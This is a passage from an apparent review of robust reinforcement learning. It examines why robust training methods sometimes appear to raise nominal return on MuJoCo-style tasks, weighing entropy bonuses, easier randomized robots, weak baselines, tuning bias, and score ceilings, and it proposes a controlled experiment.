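$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].$$

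The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy's choice of action is, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much that randomness is worth.

The entropy bonus encourages caution when failure carries a large penalty. Suppose a robot can safely choose among four actions in open space but only three at the edge of a cliff. The highest possible entropy is $\ln 4\approx1.39$ in open space and $\ln 3\approx1.10$ for a safe policy at the edge. A policy trained to be safe and have high entropy therefore keeps away from the edge, even if the route is longer. In a small grid world, raising the temperature moved the robot's path further from the cliff.

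Massiani and colleagues then trained 25 policies at each of ten temperatures on modified versions of Pendulum and Hopper. For testing, they used each policy's most likely action instead of sampling one, and added uniform noise to the commands. The table gives the average share of episodes without a failure.

| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to half the maximum command | Pendulum, noise up to the maximum | Hopper, up to half | Hopper, up to the maximum |
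|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 95% | 34% |

With no added noise, return fell as the temperature rose. The pendulum stood more upright, and Hopper moved more slowly. At high temperatures some Hoppers stood still and collected only the reward for staying up.

The Pendulum result partly reflects the design of the task. Its reward is highest at a lean of 40 degrees, which the motor is too weak to hold, so a better score always means a smaller safety margin. Policy selection may also exaggerate the loss on both tasks, because Massiani and colleagues kept the version of each policy with the highest sum of return and entropy bonus. At high temperatures, that rule can favor a random policy over a fast one.

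These results show that randomness in training can lower nominal return while raising robustness, even when the robot acts without randomness afterwards. Exploration could still cause nominal gains. An entropy bonus differs from exploration noise because it changes which policy is best, as well as which data the robot collects. The lowest temperature was also 0.1, so a small bonus could be better than none.

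### Easier robots in the mix

A robot with altered physics can be easier to control than the default. A policy might learn to walk on the easier robot first and then apply what it learned to the default one. This could have happened on Ant if a heavier torso makes the robot harder to tip over, since DR and M2TD3 trained mostly on robots with heavier torsos than the default.

No experiment has isolated this effect, so it remains a conjecture. It also can't explain the wins of methods that train only on the default body, such as PR-MDP or OA-TD3. Reddi and colleagues got poor results from starting with weak pushes, but those results are little evidence for or against the effect, because that early training was no easier than the nominal task.

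To test directly whether easy robots cause the gain, one could first train a separate standard policy on each altered robot to see which are easy to learn. One could then train DR policies on only the easier robots or only the harder ones, and compare their returns on the default robot. If the explanation is right, only the policies trained on the easier ones should beat standard training.

### Weak baselines, tuning and luck

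The early wins of RARL and the action-robust methods did not recur when the baseline was TD3, and M2TD3's apparent gain on Ant was measured against an unusually low TD3 score. OA-TD3's 24% gain on HalfCheetah would be 7% against the TD3 average of 11,300 that Tanabe and colleagues reported, although returns from different studies aren't strictly comparable.

Tuning can make a penalty appear to raise return when it doesn't. Shen and colleagues searched for the best penalty settings but left the baseline at its library defaults. They varied two settings, each over a 10,000-fold range, which makes 25 combinations if they tried every power of ten. Suppose none of the 25 is better than the baseline and each gets ten runs. The highest of the 25 averages will still lie about two standard errors above the true mean, or 0.6 of the standard deviation between runs. If that standard deviation is 20%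 of the mean return, the chosen penalty will appear to raise return by about 12%. Fresh runs with the chosen settings would remove this bias.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka's results are harder to dismiss as luck than the gain Gu and colleagues found for PPO with noisy rewards. Kobayashi and Yamanaka ran each condition 20 times and kept the same penalty settings across tasks, while Gu and colleagues ran each setting only three times.

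Kamalaruban and colleagues provide some evidence that a robust method can beat a strong baseline. A TD3 version of their method did better than SAC on every task except Walker. But this comparison concerns robustness, so it doesn't establish a nominal gain. Weak baselines and unequal tuning remain the best-supported explanation for the largest reported wins. Few studies have tested whether longer standard training would close the remaining gaps.

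### Tasks with a maximum score

Scores on InvertedPendulum are capped at 1,000, so a robust policy could hold the pole less steadily or use more effort without lowering its score. Lee and Lee's penalty score has no cap, and by that measure, with no disturbance, their robust controller did about three times worse than DDPG. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the usual score could not have shown it.

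A cap on the score can produce only a tie by itself, but it can contribute to a win if the standard policy sometimes falls, because robust training then raises the average towards the cap. This may happen in Hopper, even though its score has no formal limit. The better policies trained with RARL, SA-PPO, WocaR, BAR-PPO and OA-TD3 all have nominal returns of about 3,600 to 3,700. PPO's average is lower, probably because some of its episodes end in falls.

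HalfCheetah scores are much less limited by a ceiling, ranging from about 1,400 to 12,000 in these studies, and the losses in nominal return are clearest there. This fits the idea that score ceilings hide losses on other tasks. But HalfCheetah episodes also continue after a fall, so a cautious gait helps less, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

### An experiment to separate the causes

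A single study could test most of these explanations by training one strong algorithm in several ways and measuring every policy on the undisturbed task.

| Training | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances with ordinary updates | Exploration: most of the robust method's gain remains |
| Smoothness penalty with no disturbance | Smoothing: most of the gain remains |
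| Only the easier altered robots, or only the harder ones | Easier robots: only the easier group produces a gain |
| Standard training with an equal search for settings and several times as many steps | Weak baseline: the gain disappears |

Each kind of disturbance should start at zero strength and increase in small steps. The tasks should include HalfCheetah, where a drop in return would be visible, and Hopper, where a fall ends the episode. Researchers should also record speed, effort and falls separately to test for losses that the total return hides.

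If returns vary by 10% between runs, the study would need about 32 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% difference. Most experiments that reported nominal gains used three to ten.
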